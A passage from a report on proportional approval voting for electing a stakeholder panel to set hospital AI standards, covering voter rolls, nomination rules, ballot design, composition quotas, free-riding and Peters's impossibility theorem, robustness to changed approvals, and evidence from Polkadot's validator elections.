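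Strict checks can also distort the panel by excluding eligible voters. In the last row of the table, wrongly rejecting seven patient advocates has the same effect on the panel as accepting 26 fake industry ballots. Companies can produce a registration number in minutes, whereas a patient without current identity documents may give up. An organiser who measures only how many fakes get through could easily make the panel less representative. It would help to offer several ways to prove eligibility, publish the number of rejections in each group, and allow appeals before the vote.

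### Unequal turnout

Seven patient ballots would also be missing if seven of the 20 advocates didn't vote. Overall turnout makes no difference, because only the groups' relative sizes count. But if all the developers, deployers and workers' representatives vote, the patient advocates need 14 of their 20 ballots to keep P1.

Low turnout is sometimes harmless or even useful. Brighouse and Fleurbaey give the example of a 40% minority with high stakes that would lose a majority vote. If enough of the less concerned majority abstains, the minority wins, as it would have if votes had been weighted by stakes. In a panel election, vendors with no hospital products might also not bother to vote on a hospital standard.

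However, people also fail to vote because they lack time or information. Song argues that differences in motivation partly reflect differences in resources, since poorer people have less time for politics. Policy specialists and interest groups also find it easier to follow complicated proposals. A company can pay an employee to follow a standards process for months, while a patient would have to use free evenings or lose wages to do the same.

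Consultations on AI policy have a related problem. Ter-Minassian writes that civil society remained largely excluded from crucial parts of the negotiations over the European Union's AI Act, even though it represents the people AI affects. Brazil held hearings and consultations on its AI bill, but Ter-Minassian finds it unclear how much the responses influenced the text. These cases concern access and influence more than turnout, but they suggest that inviting people through the usual policy channels would not be enough to reach patients.

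Paying voters for their time could help. Ter-Minassian notes that the French Citizens' Convention on Climate paid its 150 members, who were chosen by lot, and compensated those who lost income.

Organisers could also adjust the weights after the vote. If only ten of the 20 patient advocates voted, each of their ballots could count twice, which would restore P1's seat. Organisers would need to know how many eligible people each group contains, and to assume that the ten who voted have similar views to the ten who didn't. If the voters were mostly staff of one well-funded charity, the adjustment would double the charity's influence.

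### Rolls that come close

The PJR theorem assumes a fixed list of voters, each with one ballot or an agreed weight. Revel and colleagues' framework for comparing selection methods also starts from a given group of $n$ people. If the organisers register the wrong people or count some twice, the theorem still holds, but for a group the panel was not supposed to represent.

A roll for a single hospital network would probably come closest to meeting this assumption. The network already has lists of its patients, staff and suppliers, created for reasons unrelated to the election. It could remove duplicates within each list and use the lists to measure turnout. People on more than one list, such as a nurse who is also a patient, could choose where to vote. The network would still have to agree weights for the three groups, because patients would otherwise far outnumber everyone else. It would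 also need trustees for patients who cannot vote, and someone other than its management to supervise the roll.

A voter roll for a national hospital standard is harder to draw up. Professional registers could identify clinicians, and accreditation records could identify hospitals, but patient groups would probably have to stand in for patients, which brings back the problems of membership and weight. For a standard on general-purpose chatbots, no comparable list exists, and a list of users would leave out people affected by others' use. Open online registration would be the easiest roll to set up in that case, but the guarantee would mean least there because the best-organised groups could decide how many voters they had.

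## Who can stand, and what voters know about them

PJR takes the list of candidates as given. If nobody acceptable to a group stands, the group has no claim to a seat under PJR, however large it is.

### Nomination

If P1 does not stand in the 100-ballot election, the 20 patient advocates return blank ballots because they approve nobody else. D1, D2 and W1 win the first three seats as before, then D3 wins at 0.055 and D4 at 0.073. This panel satisfies PJR and EJR and is even in the core, although a fifth of the voters approve nobody on it.

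Whoever draws up the shortlist can also reduce the number of seats that a large group wins and is entitled to. If a nominating committee accepted only two candidates from the developers and deployers, the panel would be D1, D2, W1, P1 and W2. The group's 55 voters would have two of the five seats, and PJR would entitle them to no more because they would have only two candidates in common.

Adding a candidate can also change who wins. When the hospital safety officer stood, P1 lost, although no voter had changed their mind about P1. *Complexity of Manipulating and Controlling Approval-Based Multiwinner Voting* (2023) defines the general problem, known as control by adding candidates, in which somebody must choose a few people to register from an unregistered pool so that favoured candidates win. The safety officer's case is the reverse, since the extra candidate makes somebody lose.

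Voting theory usually starts from a short, fixed list of options. *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of the 2016 Brexit referendum, whose ballot offered no intermediate option. The paper's method picks a few statements to represent a population's opinions, and uses a language model to write new ones. If the model does this perfectly, the chosen statements provably satisfy Balanced JR relative to every possible statement, including those that no participant proposed.

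A standards body can't create a candidate to match voters' views, but it could let anyone stand who collects a few signatures, and reopen nominations if many voters report that they accept nobody on the list. The number of signatures needs to be well below a quota. With 100 voters and five seats, a group of 17 is large enough to be sure of a seat, but a requirement of 20 signatures would exclude its candidate.

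### Cost, conflicts of interest and competence

The lost time and wages that can keep patients from voting would deter them even more from serving. If the panel meets for 20 days a year and pays nothing, the list will probably contain many candidates like D1 to D5 and very few like P1. Pay, reimbursed expenses and help with care would reduce the imbalance, but organisers would have to announce them before nominations open.

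Conflict-of-interest rules can remove candidates from the other side. Suppose the five D candidates work for companies the standard covers, and the organisers bar anyone with a financial interest. W1, P1 and W2 then win seats, no remaining candidate has any approvals, and 55 voters have nobody on the panel. A stakeholder panel exists partly to bring interested parties together, so a ban like this suits it less well than it might suit a court or a regulator.

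A cap on such members is milder. The AAAI, a scientific society for AI research, requires that fewer than half of its Executive Council have potential conflicts of interest, according to *Proportionality in Elections under Feasibility Constraints and Ranked Ballots* (Kwacz, Papasotiropoulos and Skowron, 2026). The same cap would limit a panel of five to two D candidates, so W2 would replace D3. That panel satisfies the Hare version of PJR but not the Droop version, which sequential Phragmén guarantees when there is no cap.

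Whether the cap is worth this depends on what the panel is for. A majority with money at stake is a serious problem if members are supposed to weigh evidence impartially, but if they are supposed to represent their voters, the cap only reduces one group's share. Organisers would also have to decide what counts as a conflict of interest, since a patient charity, for example, may receive donations from a vendor. Requiring every candidate to publish their employer, investments and funders seems like the minimum, and would let voters make some of these judgements themselves.

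A competence test raises a similar difficulty. Members will have to read validation studies, and a panel that cannot follow them will depend on whoever explains them. But an entry test in statistics would exclude many patients and workers who are able to judge how many missed sepsis cases are too many. Training and independent technical staff would probably be better than a test. The organisers could also require a few members to be experts, though this brings other problems.

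### What an approval means

Under PJR, a voter counts as represented by every panel member they approve. This is reasonable if an approval means the candidate would speak for the voter. But people may also approve a candidate because they recognise the name, respect the person's expertise, or merely have no objection. Peters notes a related problem in people's ratings of language models' answers, which mix judgements of quality with personal preferences. He leaves open what proportionality should mean for such a mixture.

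Suppose the 20 patient advocates also mark D1 and D2, whom they consider the least bad of the developers. D1 and D2 now have 75 supporters each and win the first two seats. W1 and D3 follow, and D4 takes the last seat with a score of 0.063, ahead of P1 on 0.077. The advocates have contributed 0.53 of a unit to electing two people they only tolerate, and as a result P1, the candidate they wanted, loses. Under PJR they still count as represented, because they approve two members.

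Respect for expertise can have a smaller effect of the same kind. If a famous researcher stood and all 100 voters approved, the researcher would win the first seat and D3 would lose the last seat. Every voter would pay the same 0.01 units, so no group would be at a disadvantage in the count. But the researcher would have won through reputation, and the ballots would not show whether any group regarded that person as its representative.

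Clear instructions would help, because "mark everyone you would accept as your representative" should produce different ballots from "mark everyone who is qualified". An organiser could ask both questions, count only the answers to the first, and publish the answers to the second as information about the candidates.

Even with good instructions, an approval ballot treats all approved candidates as equally valuable to the voter. Skowron (2026), in *A General Theory of Proportionality with Additive Utilities*, designs rules for ballots on which voters score each candidate. Voters still earn money at a constant rate, as in sequential Phragmén, but they can put off buying a candidate if they might soon afford one they value more. Such a rule could have let the advocates save for P1. But the ballot would be harder to fill in, because voters would have to decide how much better P1 is than D1.

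An unmarked name on an approval ballot is also ambiguous, because the voter may disapprove of the candidate or be neutral. *Proportional Committee Elections with Positive and Negative Votes* (2025) studies ballots on which voters can approve, disapprove or abstain. In one example, 60 of 100 voters approve every candidate in two sets. The other 40 disapprove of the first set and are neutral about the second. Every candidate in both sets has 60 approvals, so counting approvals alone cannot distinguish the sets.

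Voters may also be unsure what a candidate would do once elected. *Best-of-Both-Worlds Proportionality in Structured Committee Elections* (Avramidis, de Berg and Schmidt-Kraepelin, 2026) includes a model in which each candidate might pursue any policy within some range, and a risk-averse voter judges the candidate by the worst policy in that range. If one candidate's range lies inside another's, all risk-averse voters like the first at least as much as the second. In this model, newcomers with no public record start at a disadvantage. They could reduce this disadvantage by answering specific questions before the vote, such as whether hospitals should have to run their own tests.

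### Ballots that cover only some of the candidates

A voter can reasonably consider all the candidates when there are eight, but when there are 200, most voters will look only at the few they have heard of. Some elections also limit how many names a voter can mark (the limit on the blockchain Polkadot is 16).

*Representation with Incomplete Votes* (Halpern, Kehne and colleagues, 2022) studies this problem on Polis, an online platform where participants agree or disagree with one another's comments. Choosing a representative set of comments is formally the same as electing a committee. In a Polis discussion of ride-sharing rules in Taiwan, participants submitted 197 comments, but the average participant voted on only about 11.

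In their model, an organiser makes a query by asking a randomly chosen voter which of at most $t$ candidates they approve. An organiser who writes all the queries in advance can't guarantee even JR without an impractical number of them. For some committee sizes, the number has to grow at least as fast as $m^{11}$, where $m$ is the number of candidates. This holds even if each query reveals how the whole electorate divides over the $t$ candidates.

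Suppose there are two seats, and half the voters approve only candidate 1 while the other half approve only candidates 2 and 3. JR requires candidate 1 to win, since otherwise half the voters would have no one they approve on the panel. But all three candidates have 50% support, so their separate totals don't distinguish them. The organiser has to ask the same voters about at least two of the three to learn which candidates share supporters. If the organiser doesn't know which three of 200 candidates these are, there are 19,900 pairs to consider.

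Halpern and colleagues get a much better result by choosing each query based on earlier answers. Their algorithm starts with an arbitrary committee and shows new voters its members alongside some other candidates. It swaps a candidate in if the answers indicate that this would raise the committee's Proportional Approval Voting score by a large enough amount. The final committee satisfies EJR with high probability, and the number of voters needed grows only slightly faster than $m$ when the committee size is fixed.

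The theoretical guarantee still has little practical use for a panel. For five seats, 200 candidates and 20 candidates per voter, the formula gives an upper limit of about 4 billion queries for a 95% chance of success. If groups had to be twice as large before they could claim seats, the limit would still be about 13 million.

The experiments were much more encouraging. Halpern and colleagues used 13 Polis datasets with between 87 and 1,000 voters, each of whom judged 20 comments. An improved version of the algorithm met a condition sufficient for EJR in 83% of cases. A plain count of approvals met it in 62%, even with access to every vote. They had to estimate the votes missing from the real data, so the results partly depend on those estimates.

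These results do not cover sequential Phragmén, but it would need similar information because a candidate's score depends on which earlier winners the candidate's supporters also approved. *Robustness of Greedy Approval Rules* (2022) proves that adding a single approval can replace every member of a committee under Phragmén's rule. The proof uses specially constructed elections, but it shows that a few missing approvals are not guaranteed to make only a small difference.

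In the 100-ballot election, suppose seven of the 20 patient advocates never reach P1's entry in a long list. P1 then loses the last seat to D4, just as if those seven had not voted. The panel satisfies PJR on the marked ballots, but if the seven would have accepted P1, a full Hare quota of voters is left without a panel member they accept.

A ballot could avoid this confusion by offering three answers: accept, do not accept, and don't know. *Approval-Based Committee Voting under Incomplete Information* (2021) examines how to check a committee for JR, PJR and EJR when parts of the ballots are unknown. Here the panel fails the Hare version of PJR only if all seven would accept P1, but it fails the Droop version if at least four would. The organisers would know whom to contact before declaring a result.

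Voters may need to answer fewer questions if the candidates can be placed along a line, perhaps from the strictest regulator to the most lenient, and each voter approves one unbroken stretch of it. *Multiwinner Voting with Spatial Preferences under Incomplete Information* (2026) describes earlier work on this case, in which the number of questions per voter grows only with the logarithm of the number of seats. Real stakeholders seem unlikely to fit a single line, since someone could want strict testing rules but light disclosure rules.

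Another approach is to propose a panel and wait for objections. In *Learning Proportional Committees from Violation Feedback* (2026), an objection consists of a losing candidate, the supporters who lack representation and the number of panel members they are entitled to. The maximum number of rejected proposals depends only on the number of seats. The approach could save voters from studying hundreds of candidates who have no chance of winning. But an objection must still include a candidate, so the approach doesn't help groups that cannot find one.

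### Requirements on the panel's make-up

Many elected bodies have rules about their composition. Kwacz and colleagues mention World Athletics, whose council elections have gender and geographical requirements, and CoARA, a coalition for reforming research assessment, which also sets quotas for types of organisation on its steering board. An AI standards panel might similarly require a minimum number of technical experts or members from several world regions. (Seats reserved for interest categories such as patients are a different kind of rule, because they concern whom a member represents.)

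Suppose the 100-ballot election must produce at least two independent testing engineers, and two stand, E1 and E2. No voter knows either of them well enough to approve them. The Hare version of PJR leaves only one of the five seats free, so the panel can include one engineer but not both. The Droop version leaves no seat free, so the panel can include neither.

If the organisers insist on two seats for the engineers, D1, D2 and W1 take the other three and P1 gets none. A seven-seat panel with two seats for the engineers would avoid this, because the original five members could all serve. It would also satisfy the Hare version of PJR.

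Masařík, Pierczyński and Skowron (2023), in *A Generalised Theory of Proportionality in Collective Decision Making*, adapt both PJR and sequential Phragmén to elections with such requirements. Whenever voters buy a member, the adapted rule removes every candidate who could no longer join the panel without breaking a requirement. Their version of PJR asks whether giving a group its seats would prevent the other voters from getting theirs. A group $S$ deserves $\ell$ members if, for every set $T$ of panel members, either the requirements allow $T$ to serve alongside $\ell$ of the candidates whom everyone in $S$ approves, or

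$$\frac{|S|}{n} > \frac{\ell}{|T| + \ell}$$

If the only requirement is that the panel has $k$ members, $T$ can leave too little room for $\ell$ more only when $|T| + \ell$ is at least $k+1$, and the condition becomes the Droop quota. In the example with two engineers, D1, D2 and W1 fill the three places open to other candidates. If $T$ is these three, the patient advocates need more than $1/(3+1)$, or 25%, of the voters to deserve P1's seat. They have 20%, so the panel satisfies the new version of PJR although it fails the original. The adapted rule keeps a guarantee, but the requirement for two engineers weakens it.

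Masařík and colleagues prove that the adapted rule always satisfies their version of PJR if the requirements form a matroid, and that it can fail for any other kind of requirement. In a matroid, if one permitted set of members is smaller than another, somebody from the larger set can always join the smaller one. Minimum and maximum numbers for categories that do not overlap have this property, so a panel could set limits for each region, or for experts and non-experts.

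Overlapping categories can leave a group of voters with fewer panel members than it deserves. Suppose a two-seat panel needs at least one member who is not an engineer and at least one from outside Europe. All 100 voters approve a European engineer. Seventy of them also approve a European nurse and an engineer from Kenya, who could serve together. The rule elects the European engineer first. The second seat must then go to a non-engineer from outside Europe, even if nobody approves that person, so neither the nurse nor the Kenyan engineer can join. The 70 voters get one member, although they deserve two under the new definition. Votes against candidates also fall outside the matroid class in Masařík and colleagues' model, so combining them with sequential Phragmén would lose the exact guarantee.

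The panel can also end up disproportionate if an organiser produces a proportional ranking first, then works down it and skips anyone whom the requirements exclude. In an example from Kwacz and colleagues, ten regions each have two candidates and one seat, and in every region 51% of voters prefer the first candidate and 49% the second. A proportional ranking could alternate between the groups, listing the first candidate from region 1, then the second from region 1, then both from region 2, and so on. Working down this list gives the 51% every seat, because the first candidate from each region fills its only seat before the second is considered.

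If each of the two groups approves its own candidates, the adapted version of sequential Phragmén gives them five seats each. When the larger group wins in one region, the smaller group keeps its virtual money and spends it in another. Organisers should therefore build the requirements into the count from the start.

Gender balance can conflict with representation even when the categories do not overlap. Elkind and colleagues give an example with four voters and four seats. Three voters each approve a different man, and the fourth approves three women. JR requires all three men, so a panel with two men and two women leaves one voter without a representative. Elkind and colleagues also prove that if voters approve somebody of each gender, there is always a committee that satisfies JR and includes at least one man and one woman. Finding the most balanced committee that satisfies JR is NP-hard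 in general, though this matters less for a small panel.

Strict minimums may also be impossible to meet if too few suitable people stand. *A Rule for Committee Selection with Soft Diversity Constraints* (Aziz, 2018) treats them as targets instead. Its method looks for a committee where no single swap would bring the numbers closer to the targets without making another shortfall worse. The method starts from one ranking of the candidates and is not designed to satisfy PJR, so organisers would have to check for it separately. Soft targets still seem sensible for qualities that are scarce among the candidates, because the alternative might be an empty seat.

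Research in 2026 extended proportionality under composition requirements to richer ballots. Skowron's rules let voters give candidates numerical values, while Kwacz and colleagues use rankings. Kwacz and colleagues' method finds groups of voters who rank the same set of candidates above all others and gives the next seat to the group with the strongest claim relative to the panel members it already has. The method satisfies their proportionality condition whenever the requirements form a matroid, but can fail otherwise. They find that it has surprisingly weak guarantees of average satisfaction on approval ballots, so it is not an obvious replacement for sequential Phragmén here.

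Requiring a minimum number of members with some characteristic does not ensure that voters with that characteristic approve of them. Relia (2021), in *DiRe Committee*, distinguishes having a woman on a committee from having a member whom women voters prefer, who may or may not be a woman. If an AI panel must include one patient, developers could elect a patient who shares their views on testing, while the patient advocates' own candidate loses.

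## Strategic voting and organised blocs

Sequential Phragmén gives voters a reason to leave some acceptable candidates off their ballots, although this report has mostly assumed so far that they mark every candidate they accept. Voters who help to elect one member have less influence over the next seat, so a voter who expects a candidate to win anyway can keep that influence by not marking the candidate. Voting theorists call this free-riding.

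### Free-riding on a bridging candidate

In the election where all the workers' representatives and patient advocates approved B, honest ballots elected D1, B, D2, D3 and W1, but not P1. Suppose 19 of the 20 patient advocates instead leave B off their ballots and approve only P1.

| Seat | Next D candidate | B | Next W candidate | P1 | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.018 | 0.038 | 0.040 | 0.050 | D1 |
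| 2 | 0.036 | 0.038 | 0.040 | 0.050 | D2 |
| 3 | 0.055 | 0.038 | 0.040 | 0.050 | B |
| 4 | 0.055 | – | 0.078 | 0.052 | P1 |
| 5 | 0.055 | – | 0.078 | – | D3 |

B still wins with 26 supporters instead of 45, but the workers' representatives now pay almost all of B's cost and can no longer afford W1. The advocates have kept nearly all their money for P1, so they get two members they accept instead of one.

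If eight advocates had dropped B, P1 would have won the last seat with a score of 0.0662 against W1's 0.0670. With seven, W1 would have kept the seat, and one advocate acting alone would have changed nothing. If all 20 had dropped B, it would have tied with W1 and W2 for the third seat at 0.040 and might have lost the draw.

The advocates also can't control what the workers' representatives do. Once 19 advocates have dropped B, only two workers' representatives need to do the same for W1 to overtake B. The panel is then D1, D2, W1, P1 and D3, the same as if B had never stood. Each group has its own candidate on the panel, but B, the only candidate both groups accepted, is not elected.

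Even then, the advocates would still have P1. Twenty voters who mark only P1 are more than a Droop quota, so P1 wins however the other 80 vote. A smaller group takes a bigger risk. If only 13 advocates voted, honest ballots would still give them B. But if all 13 and one workers' representative dropped B from their ballots, the panel would be D1, D2, D3, D4 and W1, with nobody the advocates accept. Dropping B could not have won them P1 anyway, because 13 supporters can't get P1's score below 0.077, and D4 needs only 0.073.

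The proportionality guarantee therefore makes free-riding safest for groups that are large enough to win seats on their own and organised enough to vote alike.

### Peters's impossibility theorem

Changing to another proportional rule would not remove the problem. Peters (2021), in *Proportionality and Strategyproofness in Multiwinner Elections*, proved that no approval-based committee rule can meet even weak forms of both proportionality and strategyproofness. The theorem uses three conditions:

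- **Proportionality.** Suppose any two voters' ballots are either identical or have no candidate in common. If at least $n/k$ voters approve only candidate $c$, then $c$ must win.
- **Strategyproofness.** No voter can gain by leaving approved candidates off the ballot. A gain means keeping every approved member the voter would have had anyway and adding at least one more.
- **Weak efficiency.** The rule never elects a candidate nobody approves if there are enough approved candidates to fill the seats.

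No rule satisfies all three if there are at least three seats, there are more candidates than seats, and the number of voters is divisible by the number of seats. The 100-ballot election meets these conditions.

The core of the proof is an election with three voters, three seats and four candidates, where one voter is a full quota.

1. The ballots are {a, b}, {c} and {d}. Proportionality requires c and d to win, and the third seat goes to a or b. Suppose it goes to a.
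2. Now let the second voter accept a as well as c. The winners must still be a, c and d. Otherwise the second voter could drop a, which restores the ballots in step 1, and get both a and c.
3. Next, let the first voter mark only b. Now b and d must win, and the third winner has to be c. If it were a, the first voter in step 2, who accepts a and b but got only a, could have dropped a and won both.

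More changes of the same kind lead to the ballots {a, b}, {c} and {a, d}, for which the winners must be a, b and c. But the third voter could then drop a, which restores the ballots in step 1 and elects both a and d. This contradicts strategyproofness, so no such rule exists. Peters extends the result to larger elections by copying voters and adding candidates and seats.

Peters found the argument by writing the conditions as a logical formula and using a computer program to show that nothing satisfies it. The final proof is short enough to check by hand. (The original conference version had a gap, which Peters repaired in 2020 by adding the efficiency condition.)

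The theorem leaves some cases open. For small elections where the number of voters is not a multiple of the number of seats, the program found rules that meet the conditions, though nobody has a short description of them. These rules are little help to an organiser who wants the Droop version of proportionality, because Peters proves that the conflict then holds for any electorate of at least $k^2$ voters (25 for a panel of five). Another possible exception is when the candidates lie along a line and each voter approves an unbroken stretch of it. Peters's program found no impossibility there for small numbers, but whether a good rule exists is unknown.

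The theorem also doesn't show how often a voter could gain by dropping a name, how much they could gain, or how they would know. A rule fails its test if even one voter could gain this way in one election.

Allowing organisations to hold several seats each would not avoid the conflict. Delemazure, Demeulemeester and colleagues (2022), in *Strategyproofness and Proportionality in Party-Approval Multiwinner Elections*, study ballots on which voters approve parties and a party can win more than one seat. They prove a similar impossibility for rules that treat all voters alike. They then weaken strategyproofness to rule out manipulation only by voters who have no representative, reasoning that these voters have the least to lose by manipulating. Most commonly used rules fail even this weaker requirement. Chamberlin–Courant approval voting, which maximises the number of voters with at least one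 representative, meets it but ignores a group's size once the group has its first seat.

The plain count of approvals is strategyproof for individuals, since approving one candidate never takes anything away from another, but groups can still manipulate it. *An impossibility result for strongly group-strategyproof multi-winner approval-based voting* (Caragiannis, LeGrand and colleagues, 2024) covers every rule that elects a panel when all voters unanimously ask for it. It shows that when at least two candidates must lose, a coalition can manipulate any such rule in some election so that at least one member gains and none loses. Under the plain count, for example, a voter with no opinion on the last seat can help an ally by approving the ally's candidate, without losing anything. Giving up proportionality would therefore remove free-riding by individuals, but not coordination by blocs.

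### How much a free-rider needs to know

Strategyproofness is usually defined as if voters knew all the other ballots. In *Trading Proportionality for Strategic Robustness in Multi-Winner Approval Voting*, Sinay and Gonen (2026) ask how many ballots a cautious voter would need to know before voting strategically. They define dropping an approved candidate from a ballot as safe if it can never leave the voter worse off, whatever the unknown ballots contain, and leaves the voter better off in at least one case.

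Sinay and Gonen's main results concern Proportional Approval Voting. With $n$ voters and $k$ seats, a voter who knows $\lceil n/k \rceil$ other ballots can sometimes free-ride safely, while one who knows at most $\lfloor n/(k+1) \rfloor - 1$ never can. For 100 voters and five seats, these figures are 20 and 15. The upper figure comes from a case in which a voter approves $c_1$ and $c_2$ and knows that $\lceil n/k \rceil$ others approve only $c_1$. Since $c_1$ is certain to win, the voter can drop $c_1$ and give $c_2$ more support. Both figures fall as seats are added, so manipulation takes less knowledge on a larger panel. With ten seats, reliable knowledge of a tenth of the ballots can be enough, and they mention that a union branch or an organised bloc could supply it.

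They also propose a family of rules that trades proportionality for resistance to safe free-riding. A voter's $j$-th approved member counts for $d/(j+d-1)$ instead of $1/j$. With $d = 2$ and the same 100 voters, nobody who knows 24 or fewer ballots can free-ride safely. But the number of voters a group needs to be guaranteed a representative doubles from 20 to 40, so neither the workers' representatives nor the patient advocates would be guaranteed one.

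Sinay and Gonen do not analyse sequential Phragmén, and they list it as an open problem. Part of their argument still applies. If 17 known voters mark only $c_1$, the Droop version of PJR ensures that $c_1$ wins. But dropping $c_1$ can also change the order in which later candidates win, and it isn't clear that this can never hurt $c_2$. They also cite concurrent work in which a single known ballot was enough under the Method of Equal Shares, though on slightly different assumptions.

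The known voters in the safe case all approve just one candidate. An advocate who knew that all 25 workers' representatives approved B would not have the same assurance, because those voters also approve W1 and W2, and their money may go to those candidates first.

Lackner, Maly and Nardi (2023), in *Free-Riding in Multi-Issue Decisions*, reach a similarly mixed conclusion about a related setting, in which voters decide several separate questions and the method compensates voters who lost earlier ones. They show that free-riding is possible under almost every rule they study. But under rules that decide the questions in sequence, it can leave the free-rider worse off later, and working out whether it will help is computationally hard even with full information. In their simulations, free-riding helped more often than it hurt, but the risk of harm was still significant. They did not test Phragmén's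 rule.

### How far one changed approval can reach

Mistakes by voters and data-entry staff can alter ballots, as strategy can. Under Phragmén's rule, adding one approval can replace the whole committee, and *Robustness of Approval-Based Multiwinner Voting Rules*, published in January 2026, shows that moving an approval from one candidate to another can do the same. Adding, removing or moving a single approval can therefore replace all five members of a five-person panel, compared with at most one under the plain count.

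For five seats, the construction has candidates a1 to a5 and b1 to b5, and one voter for each possible pair of an a and a b, who approves both. That makes 25 voters, and every candidate has five supporters. One more voter casts a blank ballot. All ten candidates tie at 0.200, and if the tie-breaking order favours the b candidates, they win every seat. If the blank voter instead approves a1, that candidate wins first, at 0.167, and the election uses up the money of one supporter of each b candidate. At 0.200, the supporters of a2 to a5 can pay for all four remaining seats, but no b candidate's supporters have enough money for one.

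A real election is very unlikely to have a ten-way tie, so average behaviour matters more. *Robustness of Greedy Approval Rules* tested average behaviour by randomly adding or removing approvals in simulated elections with 100 voters, 100 candidates and ten seats. Phragmén's rule and the plain count responded so similarly that their results were often hard to tell apart. Results changed more easily when voters had less in common, and when they approved 30% of the candidates instead of 10%. This suggests that how close the election is matters more than which of these two rules is used.

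Even so, committees can be quite unstable. In *Multiwinner Temporal Voting with Aversion to Change* (2024), randomly changing 1% of the approvals replaced two of ten members on average in some simulated elections. That figure is for two seat-by-seat rules other than sequential Phragmén. Committees generally changed less in elections where voters and candidates were points on a plane.

A deliberate attacker could also do more damage than random errors suggest. Finding the smallest number of changes that would alter the result is NP-complete under Phragmén's rule, which hinders both attackers and auditors who want to publish a margin of victory. *Approval-Based Committee Voting in Practice* (2023) measures the cost of replacing elected members on the blockchain Polkadot. For a small standards panel, organisers could rerun the count with plausible changes to each group's ballots. In the free-riding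 example, they would find that B kept a seat by a margin of two ballots.

### Who can coordinate

One advocate acting alone could not have won P1 a seat, so free-riding in these elections mostly takes a group. Someone has to estimate how others will vote, work out which candidate to leave off the ballot, and persuade enough voters to do so.

Trade associations are well placed to do this because they have membership lists, paid staff and regular meetings, and can poll members privately and send them a recommended ballot. In the earlier example, all 100 voters approve the famous researcher. Suppose an association tells all 55 developers and deployers to leave the researcher off their ballots.

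| Who leaves the researcher off | Panel |
|---|---|
| Nobody | Researcher, D1, D2, W1, P1 |
| 55 developers and deployers | Researcher, D1, D2, D3, W1 |
| The same 55 and 8 patient advocates | Researcher, D1, D2, D3, P1 |
| Everybody | D1, D2, D3, W1, P1 |

The researcher still wins with 45 supporters, but the workers' representatives and patient advocates now carry the whole load of that seat. As a result, D3 replaces P1 on the panel. The association doesn't need full compliance, because 21 of the 55 are enough. It also risks little, because the bloc is large enough to be sure of three panel members of its own, which is as many acceptable members as it had with honest ballots.

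Eight patient advocates can win back P1's seat by also dropping the researcher, who has exactly the same supporters as B had once the developers and deployers have done so. But the advocates would need to know what the association had done and agree on a response before voting closed. Patients who have never met are unlikely to manage this. A national patient charity might, and a union certainly could, so the divide is more between organised and unorganised voters than between industry and everyone else. If the advocates did win the seat back, W1 would lose theirs, and the group that started the exchange would keep its extra seat.

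Lieberman and Jones (2026), in *Strategic Voting Axioms for Multiwinner Elections*, repeat the argument that voters with more resources for finding strategies have an unfair advantage. Their own results are for ranked ballots, but the argument applies fairly strongly here too. A good check of the voter roll could catch duplicate registrations, which break the rules, but it wouldn't stop a group from recommending a ballot, because that is allowed and the voters who follow the recommendation are real.

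Some coordination is legitimate, though. When the advocates split between P1 and P2, they would have saved their seat if four of P2's supporters had agreed to mark P1 as well. Those four would have been adding a candidate they could accept, whereas free-riders leave out a candidate they approve of. Organisers can't tell from a ballot whether a voter has done either.

### Secret ballots, polls and ballot lengths

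A secret ballot would stop an association from checking whether members followed its advice. This matters most when members might otherwise be pressured, as a small vendor might be by a large one it depends on. Secrecy would be less effective against free-riding that benefits the whole bloc, because members would have little reason to ignore the advice, and in the last example the tactic would still work if 34 of the association's 55 members did.

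Secrecy also makes auditing harder, since outsiders need the ballots to check the count. Publishing the ballots without names would let them do so, but an approval ballot with many candidates can still identify the voter. With 20 candidates there are over a million possible ballots, so an association could ask each member to also approve a different combination of candidates with no chance of winning, then look for those combinations in the published ballots. If the voters are organisations, such as unions, their own members may reasonably want to know how they voted, and secrecy makes the organisations harder to hold to account.

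Restricting published polls would make it harder for everyone to guess who is safe, but it would least affect groups that can poll their own members. The trade association would still have its private information, while the advocates would lose a public source and, with it, a chance to notice that they were about to split between P1 and P2. It would probably be fairer for the organisers to run and publish one poll, although this would also help free-riders. Sinay and Gonen's thresholds assume knowledge of individual ballots, so they do not establish how much a voter could safely do with totals alone.

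If every ballot had to name a fixed number of candidates, a free-rider could no longer simply delete B, but could replace B with a candidate nobody else supports and lose nothing. Honest voters would do worse, because a patient advocate who accepts only P1 would have to mark people they don't want. In the earlier example, marking D1 and D2 as the least bad developers was enough to make the advocates lose P1.

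Limiting how many names voters can mark can make coordination more valuable. Suppose each voter in the original 100-ballot election could mark at most two names. If all 55 developers and deployers chose D1 and D2, they would win two seats, and W2 would take the fifth. If an association told them to spread their marks evenly over D1, D2 and D3, they would win three. Lieberman and Jones found that the treatment of short ballots also matters in ranked elections. Under two of the rules they studied, one way of scoring unranked candidates encourages voters to leave names off, while the other encourages them to rank rivals insincerely low.

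Of these measures, a secret ballot with published anonymous records looks the most worthwhile, especially with a short candidate list, which leaves less room for signatures. Allowing ballots of any length and running an official poll would at least not add to the advantage that organised groups already have. Scattered patients would still lack a trade association's staff and membership lists, but organisers could narrow that gap by paying for patient groups to meet and compare candidates before the vote.

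## Results from elections that use the rule

Most of the evidence on how sequential Phragmén behaves with real ballots comes from Polkadot, a blockchain (a ledger of transactions that many computers maintain together). About once a day, Polkadot elects a limited number of operators, called validators. Only validators may add entries to the ledger, which stays secure as long as fewer than a third of them cheat.

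### Polkadot's validator elections

Anyone can stand as a validator. The voters are people and companies that hold Polkadot's currency, DOT, and each can approve up to 16 candidates. A ballot's weight is the voter's stake, meaning the amount of DOT behind it. Voters receive a payment when candidates they approved win and do the job properly. In the years with published data, they could also lose part of their stake if a validator they backed broke the rules. (A 2026 vote removed that risk, according to *Polkadot Socials Daily Digest* (2026).)

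*Approval-Based Committee Voting in Practice* collected 496 Polkadot elections held between July 2021 and May 2023. Each had between 18,202 and 48,025 voters and between 920 and 1,080 candidates. Polkadot used sequential Phragmén to fill 297 seats. The study rounded the number of seats to 300 and recounted the same ballots under six rules, including a plain count of approvals.

| Average over the 496 elections | Plain count | Sequential Phragmén |
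|---|---|---|
| Losing candidates with a claim under JR | 28.3 | 0 |
| Losing candidates with a claim under EJR+ | 32.3 | 0 |
| Winners whom a voter approves, weighted by stake | 9.1 | 8.6 |
| New stake needed to take a third of the seats | 14% | 40% |
| New stake needed to take half the seats | 27% | 79% |

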